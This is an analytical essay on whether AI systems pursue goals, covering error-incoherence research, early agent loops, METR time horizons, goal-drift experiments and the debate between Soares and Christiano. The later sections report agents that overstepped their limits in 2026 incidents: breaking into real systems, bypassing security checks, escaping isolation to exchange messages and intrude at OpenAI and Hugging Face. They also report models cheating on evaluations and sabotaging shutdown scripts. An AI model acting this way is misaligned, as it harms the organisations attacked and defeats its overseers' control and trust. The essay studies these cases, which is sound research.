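All these measurements begin with a goal that the researchers chose. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this choice depends on the observer. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it maximises some score. Their main example is a mouse heading for cheese in a maze. The mouse may be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each description predicts the same path. Adding detail to the goal makes the problem worse, because a tennis player who is trying to win may play many of the same shots as one who is trying to win by a wide margin.

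In other cases the definition fails entirely. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that "wants" to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one wandering at random. When two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the best behaviour soon becomes impractical to calculate.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system solves the problem, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than guessing. This is fairly weak evidence, because they tried only two types of classifier, and only on raw weights. But in the Sokoban research, probes of a network's activations recovered its plans well.

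Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the method of Everitt and colleagues, which estimates ability first, might handle some of the odd cases. The method doesn't remove the ambiguity about which goal to name. Experiments can reduce that ambiguity, though they can't rule out every alternative description. For example, "reach the goal square" and "collect the key, then reach the goal square" predict the same moves when a locked door blocks the way, but not when there is no door. Without the door, GPT-OSS-20B left the key behind in 83% of runs, which fits the first description.

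### Consistent mistakes and random ones

When a model fails to achieve its goal, it may have been consistently pursuing a different goal or none in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each kind of failure contributes in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their results suggested that very capable AI might fail more often by acting incoherently, as "a hot mess", than by pursuing the wrong goal.

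The measure starts from a standard formula in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between a system's average result and the target. *Variance* is how much its results scatter around their own average. A robot that always takes Maria's parcel to the desk next to hers has bias and no variance. A robot that leaves parcels at random desks all around hers has mostly variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

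error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if every mistake is the same on every run, and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose two agents each fail 40% of the time, with a success scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The first always fails the same tasks, so its variance on each task is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 40% chance of failing each task. Its average score on each is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the target, so its bias² is 0.16. Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and its error-incoherence is 0.24/(0.16 + 0.24) = 0.6.

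| Agent | Failure rate | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tasks | 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails any task at random | 40% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Fails any task at random, after improvement | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

If the second agent improves until it fails only 5% of the time, its error-incoherence rises to 0.95, even though its results vary much less than before. For an agent with the same chance *f* of failing each task, bias² is *f*² and variance is *f*(1 − *f*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *f*, which approaches its maximum as failures become rarer. The measure describes how much of the remaining error comes from variance, so an agent that nearly always reaches its goal can still have a high value.

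### What Hägele and colleagues found

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, the main version of their measure uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances, but they report similar results with other versions.

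The clearest finding was that, in every setting, models' errors were more incoherent on questions that took them more reasoning or more actions. These questions were generally harder, but the pattern also held among answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence than those with less, though they were about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models. Averaging several answers reduced it further, since averaging shrinks variance but does not change bias. If the second agent's scores were averaged over four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.06, its bias² would stay at 0.16, and its error-incoherence would drop from 60% to 27%.

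Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test in which the right goal was known exactly. They trained small language models to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Each model read its current position as digits and predicted the next step, then continued from its own predictions. Bias was how far the average end point was from the target, and variance was how widely the end points were scattered. Larger models had less of both, but bias fell faster with size. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

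To explain such results, the paper describes language models as *dynamical systems*, systems whose state changes according to a rule. A model moves from state to state as it writes, but nothing in the rule requires it to move towards a goal. Developers have to train it to behave like an optimiser, and the paper argues that very few possible dynamical systems behave this way. It also points to compounding errors, which an agent in the real world often can't undo.

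This claim is close to the premise that a statistical system merely produces likely output, but it applies only to default behavior. Training can change that behavior, which is largely the purpose of reinforcement learning.

The paper also cites a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its senior researchers. Sohl-Dickstein asked scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence, and the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence. The instructions mentioned both having a single fixed goal and not undermining oneself, and an entity can do one without the other. A thermostat may seem more coherent than Google because its purpose is simpler, but that doesn't make it more effective.

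### Disputes over the word "incoherent"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, argues that the paper switches between a technical and an ordinary meaning of "incoherent". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan. On the technical measure, a model with a very small variance and an even smaller bias is extremely incoherent, though it is nearly always right, and a rock is perfectly coherent. The critique also disputes the paper's emphasis on model size. When the researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 models on general knowledge questions, error-incoherence fell with model size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

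It raises two further objections. The first is that the small models' bias in the artificial test came from a lack of ability, so the test is weak evidence about whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal. The second is that the rarity of optimisers among dynamical systems doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce one, since systems that write grammatical English are also rare and training produces them.

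Readers of the critique raised other problems. One pointed out that the best policy in a game is sometimes random, as in poker, so the measure can treat ideal play as noise. The questions themselves may also explain the finding about longer reasoning. For some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one could support any of them. Longer answers would then vary more even if long reasoning doesn't make models erratic.

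David Johnston defended the research in the comments, arguing that a system with strong planning ability and the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. If capable models instead fail in varied ways, that is some evidence against the feared combination of great ability and a fixed wrong goal. The argument is reasonable, but it wouldn't apply to a system that behaved well during tests in order to pursue its goal later.

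One of the researchers replied that some of the criticism was right and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. The team then revised the paper and its summary on Anthropic's blog, which now use the term "error-incoherence" and describe its relationship to model size as inconsistent. The summary calls the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. It also says the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers and so can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals.

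In their revised paper, Hägele and colleagues add that part of a model's bias can come from training on the wrong objective, which matters for reward hacking. They believe this played no meaningful role in their tasks, where the right answer was clear. When developers do reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect the resulting bias to make up most of the error as models become more capable, because better training removes the other sources of error but not this one. Their results therefore give no reason to expect a capable model trained on a faulty reward to fail at random.

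### Measuring the same answers another way

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the original data and found that the measure itself could produce the reported effect of size. In the main tests of size, each answer was a single letter. Averaging the logarithms of such answers puts almost all the weight on whichever letter is most common. If that letter is correct, the formula finds no bias and counts every error as variance. They demonstrated this with invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options:

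| How the nine answers split | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1 |
| One correct, eight giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four correct, three for one wrong answer and two for the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.94 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score, slightly higher than the score of a model that picks each answer equally often.

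Over a whole test, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to that question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a weak model answers 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to 60 of them and gets the other 40 right seven times in ten. It departs from its usual answers 120 times and is wrong 720 times, so its score is about 0.17. A stronger model is always wrong on 5 questions and gets the other 95 right nine times in ten. It departs from its usual answers 95 times and is wrong 145 times, so its score is about 0.66. The stronger model's incoherence score is about four times as high, even though it changes its answers less often.

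Graham and colleagues tried four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, on the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions. In each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest. The result was the same on the science questions. This undermines the claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions. It casts less doubt on the finding about longer reasoning, because the same flaw should usually lower the score on harder questions, where models are wrong more often, but Hägele and colleagues found that the score rose.

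Graham and colleagues argue that a model that gives different answers isn't always inconsistent, since the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options. As an example of ambiguity, they cite experiments in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down in the middle of a task. Most of this resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly gave allowing the shutdown priority over finishing the task.

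They therefore wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another language model grouped the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average. Each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. These questions resemble what developers train models to answer well, so the models may be less consistent elsewhere.

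Models given extra training on narrow, undesirable material were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave the equivalent of about 2.4 different positions per question. Asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. The insecure-code model also became worse at mathematics, but other narrowly trained versions contradicted themselves without getting worse at it. Two versions trained on politically slanted answers about economics were as consistent as the original when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data. All these models chose their words by sampling, so the large differences in consistency came from their training.

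## Language-model agents on long tasks

A model whose answers vary from run to run can still do well on single questions. This variation is a bigger problem in a task with hundreds of steps, because the agent has to return to the same goal after every setback. The first widely known language-model agents were designed to do this by storing the goal in the software around the model.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

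In the spring of 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT and the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI. Both programs called OpenAI's GPT models over and over. BabyAGI stored an objective and a list of tasks, and repeated four steps:

1. Take the first task from the list and ask the model to do it, given the objective and the results of related tasks.
2. Store the result.
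3. Ask the model what new tasks the result calls for, and add them to the list.
4. Ask the model to reorder the list to suit the objective.

AutoGPT let the user state several goals. At each step, the model wrote its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, such as a web search. The program ran the command and added the result to the next prompt. Both programs used a written goal throughout, which brought them close to explicit goal-directed designs. However, their code did not make the model predict and compare the effects of different actions.

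Early language-model agents such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI attracted enormous attention but finished few long tasks. Users watched them repeat searches, wander into side tasks and announce success without having achieved anything. If an agent looking for the cheapest courier from Turin to Rome adds two new tasks for each one it finishes, a list that starts with one task has 21 after the agent has completed 20. The original BabyAGI also had no step for checking whether it already had the answer. AutoGPT's self-criticism was of limited use, because the model that had made a mistake also had to spot it. GPT-4 could usually take in only about 8,000 tokens at the time, and its training had mostly prepared it to write one good reply. Uncorrected errors also compounded over long tasks. These agents found it easier to keep the goal in view than to carry out the steps, which was where they mainly failed.

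### Simpler loops and longer tasks

Many agents in 2026 run on a plainer loop, often called ReAct. The model reasons in writing, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it declares the task finished. No separate program maintains a task list, though the model can write one. However, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that widely used agent systems still split goals into subgoals and check whether the agent has met the goal before it stops. According to the paper, an agent may not carry out its plan, and a check may find a mistake only after the agent has wasted a lot of work.

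METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures agents by how long their tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, skilled contractors attempt the work, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written like this:

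P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵏ*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With *k* = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and agents usually finish several times faster.

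METR originally estimated a time horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4, the best model available to AutoGPT. Its estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so chance explains only some of its failures.

METR then began to run out of long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating also made the measurements less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert gives the model's horizon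 as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours takes about four doublings, or 15 months at that pace, which fits the dates.

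The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The blogger ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans to METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

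Agents do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the updated plot, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from comparing tidy tasks with messy ones, but most people would want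 an agent for messy work.

### What the loop contributed

Comparing AutoGPT with 2026 agents can't establish that AutoGPT had the wrong idea and that reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks supplied what was missing. Between 2023 and 2026 the models also became larger, processed far more text at once and learned from better data. A fair test would put a 2026 model into AutoGPT's loop and a 2023 model into a modern one.

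The pattern of results suggests that training is a large part of the explanation. Agents improved most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, and they lag on tasks that need judgement, where it is hard to apply. But tasks with checkable answers may also be easier for other reasons, such as clearer instructions.

*Push Your Agent* showed gains from better record-keeping, so the loop still matters. But the 2023 agents probably lacked competence at individual steps and at recovering from errors, which no task list could provide. A better loop helps a model that already has some of that competence. None of this counts against explicit goals, because a 2026 agent also has its goal written in the prompt.

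### Soares's argument that long tasks require wanting

By late 2023, some people were saying that language models had turned out not to want anything, and that those who had expected goal-driven AI should change their minds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models of the day were also bad at long tasks. He argued that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were "more-or-less the same fact".

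Soares uses "want" in a behavioural sense. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

The argument is that a long task in the real world involves surprises nobody can plan for, and an agent that went after something new at each surprise would rarely finish. An agent that does finish must therefore keep returning to its target. When the delivery robot finds the lift shut, then the ramp blocked, then Maria at a different desk, it delivers the parcel only if it keeps the goal of getting it to Maria each time it changes its plan. Soares thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to succeed at such tasks without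 more of this wanting.

He also claimed that the AI need not want what its developers trained it to want, though he admitted giving even less argument for this. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, for example, but they invented birth control. An AI that is good at removing obstacles but has the wrong goal might treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

### Christiano's reply

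Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, replied in the comments that Soares was overstating the connection. He argued that a system may be very good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X in the sense that matters for AI risk. He proposed asking the same system how to maximise Y. If it does this just as well, it has a general skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and whoever writes the question chooses the goal.

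Christiano accepted that a language model in a loop would, by Soares's definition, already want things, since it proposes ways to reach whatever its user asks for and adapts them to obstacles. But arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants, and a want that changes with the prompt is easy to control. He thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of "want". He predicted instead that systems that earn high reward in many settings are likely to want reward, or something correlated with it, and that this depends more on general competence than on long tasks.

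In an earlier comment that one participant quoted, Soares objected to simply asking for a plan because reality is too large for a complete one. Even in chess, nobody can write down all the moves before the game begins, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Another commenter replied that one can ask for the next action at every step. People could even train an AI for a six-month project by rating each hour of its work, and it might then aim for good hourly ratings without wanting anything six months away.

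One critic expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing novels with foreshadowing, "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI-written novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels from an ordinary bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, AI as tool-like as GPT-4 could write them. He also expected most agency to come from the surrounding software. Someone objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was the whole disagreement.

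A reviewer later called the essay's main point important but not new. The reviewer noted that an AI, like a person, can want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and can put integrity first when the two conflict.

### Drift from an assigned goal

If Soares is right, an agent that reliably finishes long tasks must keep hold of its goal, and an agent that loses its goal should fail. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), measured how well four models from 2024 held on. Each managed a simulated investment fund with an assigned goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The researchers sorted the shares so that each one suited either that goal or a competing one, such as profit. The main drift score compares an agent's spending with its own behaviour in an undisturbed run:

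drift = share of budget spent on the goal without pressure − share spent on it in the test

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies when left alone and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. Any movement towards the goal counts as a drift of 0.

In one test, agents were told either to cut emissions or to make money. Over 30 trading quarters, they received emails and news stories that favoured the other goal but never told them to switch. When the prompt only stated the goal, final drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. When the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", drift nearly disappeared. The most effective emails appealed to helpfulness, such as by saying that pension funds needed the profits, which suggests that values from training were competing with the instruction.

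In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters as a means to its real goal, then switch to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch. In the longest version with hostile messages, though, it often failed to sell the high-profit shares it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

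To look for the cause, Arike and colleagues then filled the gap with one repeated token, which kept the original instruction just as far back. The agents drifted much less in nearly every case. They drifted more when the researchers filled the record with examples of the agent replying in gibberish, as if the agents were continuing whatever pattern they found. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so this explanation is only plausible, but it fits a system trained to predict text. After an agent has bought profitable shares 64 times, the most likely next entry in its record is another such purchase.

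Later models keep to their goals more reliably. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models running a simulated hedge fund mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the original goal. That would matter in practice, because companies often have one agent take over another's work.

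Agents can also break down on long runs without any outside pressure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. These meltdowns show no clear connection with the model running out of room for its history. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped. It therefore seems that training can make models better at keeping hold of a goal, although they still sometimes lose it.

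### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several agents pursued their tasks far past the limits people had intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

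In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to think the real systems were part of the simulation. By September it considered this too generous. It found *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, and *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The models differed a good deal:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers re-ran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
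- An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real. In most re-runs it carried on, so stopping may have been luck.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation. Stronger evidence to the contrary made it mention possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and only unambiguous proof made it stop.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that agents had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to evade oversight.

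OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, the user told it to post its results only in an internal channel, while the benchmark's instructions said to publish them, and the model spent an hour getting past a barrier to do so. In another, it disguised part of its work to get past a security check and openly stated that this was the purpose.

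A larger incident followed in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately in a security evaluation found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

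Most of the agents had already found the answer they were sent to find by cheating. They carried on for days because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so the extra intrusions gained them nothing. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. Others read the messages and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

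METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list shows that agents can behave this way, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they do, because METR collected only cases of misbehaviour.

### LeCun's reading

Yann LeCun was not alarmed, and told Fortune that the agents had done what people asked of them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

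LeCun's account is fairly convincing for the Anthropic incidents. Better isolation would have prevented them, as the company agrees, and Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. The account is much less convincing for the OpenAI model that got round a security check and reported doing so, or for the Hugging Face agent that noted its attack was probably unauthorised and continued. Both had information about what people wanted but prioritised completing the task.

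LeCun's reading is also hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't pursue goals. If the agents spent hours doing what people asked, finding a new route whenever someone blocked the old one, they were pursuing a goal that someone had given them. They caused far more trouble than a system that only produced likely text would have.

### Whose goal it was

Persistence towards an assigned task ends when the task does, and a different prompt redirects it. A system's own lasting goal would show up across unrelated tasks and would sometimes work against the assigned one. The investigators found almost entirely persistence towards assigned tasks. Anthropic's models never left the exercise they had been given, even while doing serious damage.

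This supports half of Soares's argument. OpenAI built a model for longer tasks, and it was much more stubborn about obstacles, including ones people had put there on purpose. But a model can be stubborn and still respect limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after studying the incident, so the result may not carry over to situations nobody has thought of. Still, one would expect this result if the reviewer was right that a model can want to finish a task but want more strongly to stay within bounds.

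Soares's critics were right that AI could take on much longer tasks without clear signs of goals that carry across situations. They were less accurate in expecting agency to come mostly from the surrounding software, because the loops in that software became simpler while the models became more persistent. The software can still restrain the models. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

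Two findings don't fit the view that agents simply follow their assigned task. The agents that went to work for the group had abandoned their assigned goal, but their new aims came from other agents' messages, so this looks more like drift than a goal of their own. The agents that kept working to satisfy an imagined grader are stronger evidence of such a goal, because passing the grader is a target that could carry over from one task to the next. Christiano predicted something close to this in 2023, and Højmark and colleagues had already found late versions of o3 following the grader's preferences in coding tasks. During an evaluation, however, passing the grader and completing the task usually require the same actions, so the records of the incident can't show which of the two the agents were pursuing.

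## What the record of AI methods says about which approach will prevail

By 2026, language models trained by reinforcement learning could pursue an assigned goal for days. People who try to predict from history whether such systems will stay ahead usually start with a short essay by Sutton.

### What "The Bitter Lesson" claims

Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" because computation keeps getting cheaper. Over a project of a few years, researchers treat the available computation as fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what they know about the problem. Over a longer period, methods that can use more computation overtake such programs.

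Suppose expert knowledge improves a program as much as a tenfold increase in computation would. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, a rival that relies on computation alone catches up in under seven years, and after twenty years it has about 1,000 times the computation it started with. The program with expert knowledge could run on the faster computers too, but Sutton thinks built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that stop it from benefiting from the extra computation.

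Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. In his examples, they beat methods built on knowledge of a domain, such as how chess masters think or how the vocal tract works. A goal is not that kind of knowledge. Both the winning and losing chess programs needed a line of code specifying that checkmate wins. Sutton ends the essay by calling for "AI agents that can discover like we can".

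The lesson does count against one kind of explicit goal, an objective made up of a long list of human judgements. Writing a formula for a helpful answer by hand would be as hard to complete as writing a full description of an office, and developers turned to learned reward models instead.

### Five cases

Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Machine translation isn't among them but followed a similar course.

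| Task | What lost | What won | Did an explicit goal lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Rules about words and speech sounds | Probabilities learned from recordings | No, neither side acted towards an outcome |
| Machine translation | Dictionaries and grammars written by linguists | Probabilities, then neural networks, learned from translated text | No, for the same reason |
| Image recognition | Hand-designed visual features | Features learned by neural networks | No, for the same reason |
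| Chess | Programs built on human understanding of chess | Deep search on special hardware | No, the winner searched for a win |
| Go | Hand-written knowledge of the game | Search, with learning from self-play | No, the winner searched for a win |

In speech recognition, the statistical method was the *hidden Markov model*, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce sounds with some probability. The recogniser picks the words that maximise

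P(sounds | words) × P(words)

Suppose the sounds fit "wreck a nice beach" better than "recognise speech", with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. If people say the second phrase a hundred times as often, it is about 67 times as likely to be what the speaker said. The program can choose between the phrases without a handwritten rule. But people still have to specify how it scores sentences, and it has to search through possible sentences for the one with the best score.

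Sutton's account of speech recognition is slightly oversimplified. He describes a 1970s competition, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, that statistical methods won. But Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon program that met DARPA's target in 1976, searched a network compiled from hand-written grammar and pronunciations. Fully statistical systems took over later.

IBM researchers applied the same formula to translation around 1990, using Canadian parliamentary records in English and French. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. The old and new systems both aimed at a good translation but differed in where their knowledge of language came from.

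The turning point in image recognition was a 2012 contest on the ImageNet collection of photographs. A neural network failed to include the right label among its five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The runner-up also learned to classify images from data, but it used features that people had designed. The result was not a victory of statistics over goals, because both systems were statistical and the runner-up differed in its hand-designed features, not in being goal-directed.

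Chess is evidence against the view that explicit goals failed in AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second in search of a win. Sutton recalls that this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had hoped for a program that understood the game as people do. But Deep Blue did contain a lot of chess knowledge, including an evaluation with about 8,000 features. Programs had similar success at Go about twenty years later, and AlphaGo Zero then learned the game without human examples, though it was still given the rules and the goal.

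Explicit planners lost only in robotics, where Brooks's layered robots worked in offices where robots with central planners had failed. Even there, much of the planners' difficulty came from the hand-written model of the world.

The computer scientist Nello Cristianini describes the history of AI as a "shortcut". After years of trying to capture whatever makes things intelligent, researchers settled for producing "purposeful behaviour", and found that machines could produce it by exploiting statistical patterns in their surroundings. On this account, machines still pursue goals, but they do so with statistics and a great deal of data instead of explicit rules. Cristianini thinks recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, represent AI agents better than theorem provers do. That contrast is weaker now, since AlphaProof, a theorem prover, learned from data which steps to try.

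### Brooks's reply, and the trouble with picking cases

Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within a week that human design had moved to a different part of the system. His first example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for labelling images. A network that connected each of 40,000 pixels to each of 40,000 outputs would need 1.6 billion weights. A convolutional layer can slide one 3 × 3 filter, with nine weights, over the whole image. This design relies on its designers' knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

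Brooks also counted labelling training images, choosing a network and designing special chips as human ingenuity. He complained that vision networks lacked knowledge that would have helped them. One classified a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign, although any driver knows that stop signs are red.

Later results partly contradicted Brooks. In 2020, Google researchers tested a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on images. It has much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks do. It did worse than they did when trained on about a million images and better when trained on 300 million. Brooks could answer that collecting 300 million images is also human work, which would count under his proposed standard of the total cost of a solution. The classical planner, which nearly matched Gemini while running on a single processor core, did very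 well by that standard.

A sensible compromise, suggested in a comment under Brooks's essay, is to build in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones. Convolution mostly does this, unlike a rule such as "always take the lift".

Sutton's set of cases is also small, and he chose it knowing how each one turned out. Three of the four drew on the same advance, deep learning, within a few years of one another, so they are not independent evidence. The list leaves out methods that used a lot of computation and still failed, such as brute-force search in Go. A typical position allows about 35 moves in chess and about 250 in Go, so without pruning, 1,000 times more computation lets a program look about two moves further ahead in chess and only about one in Go. Brute-force search therefore kept failing at Go after it had beaten Kasparov at chess, and progress required a better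 way to guide the search as well as faster machines.

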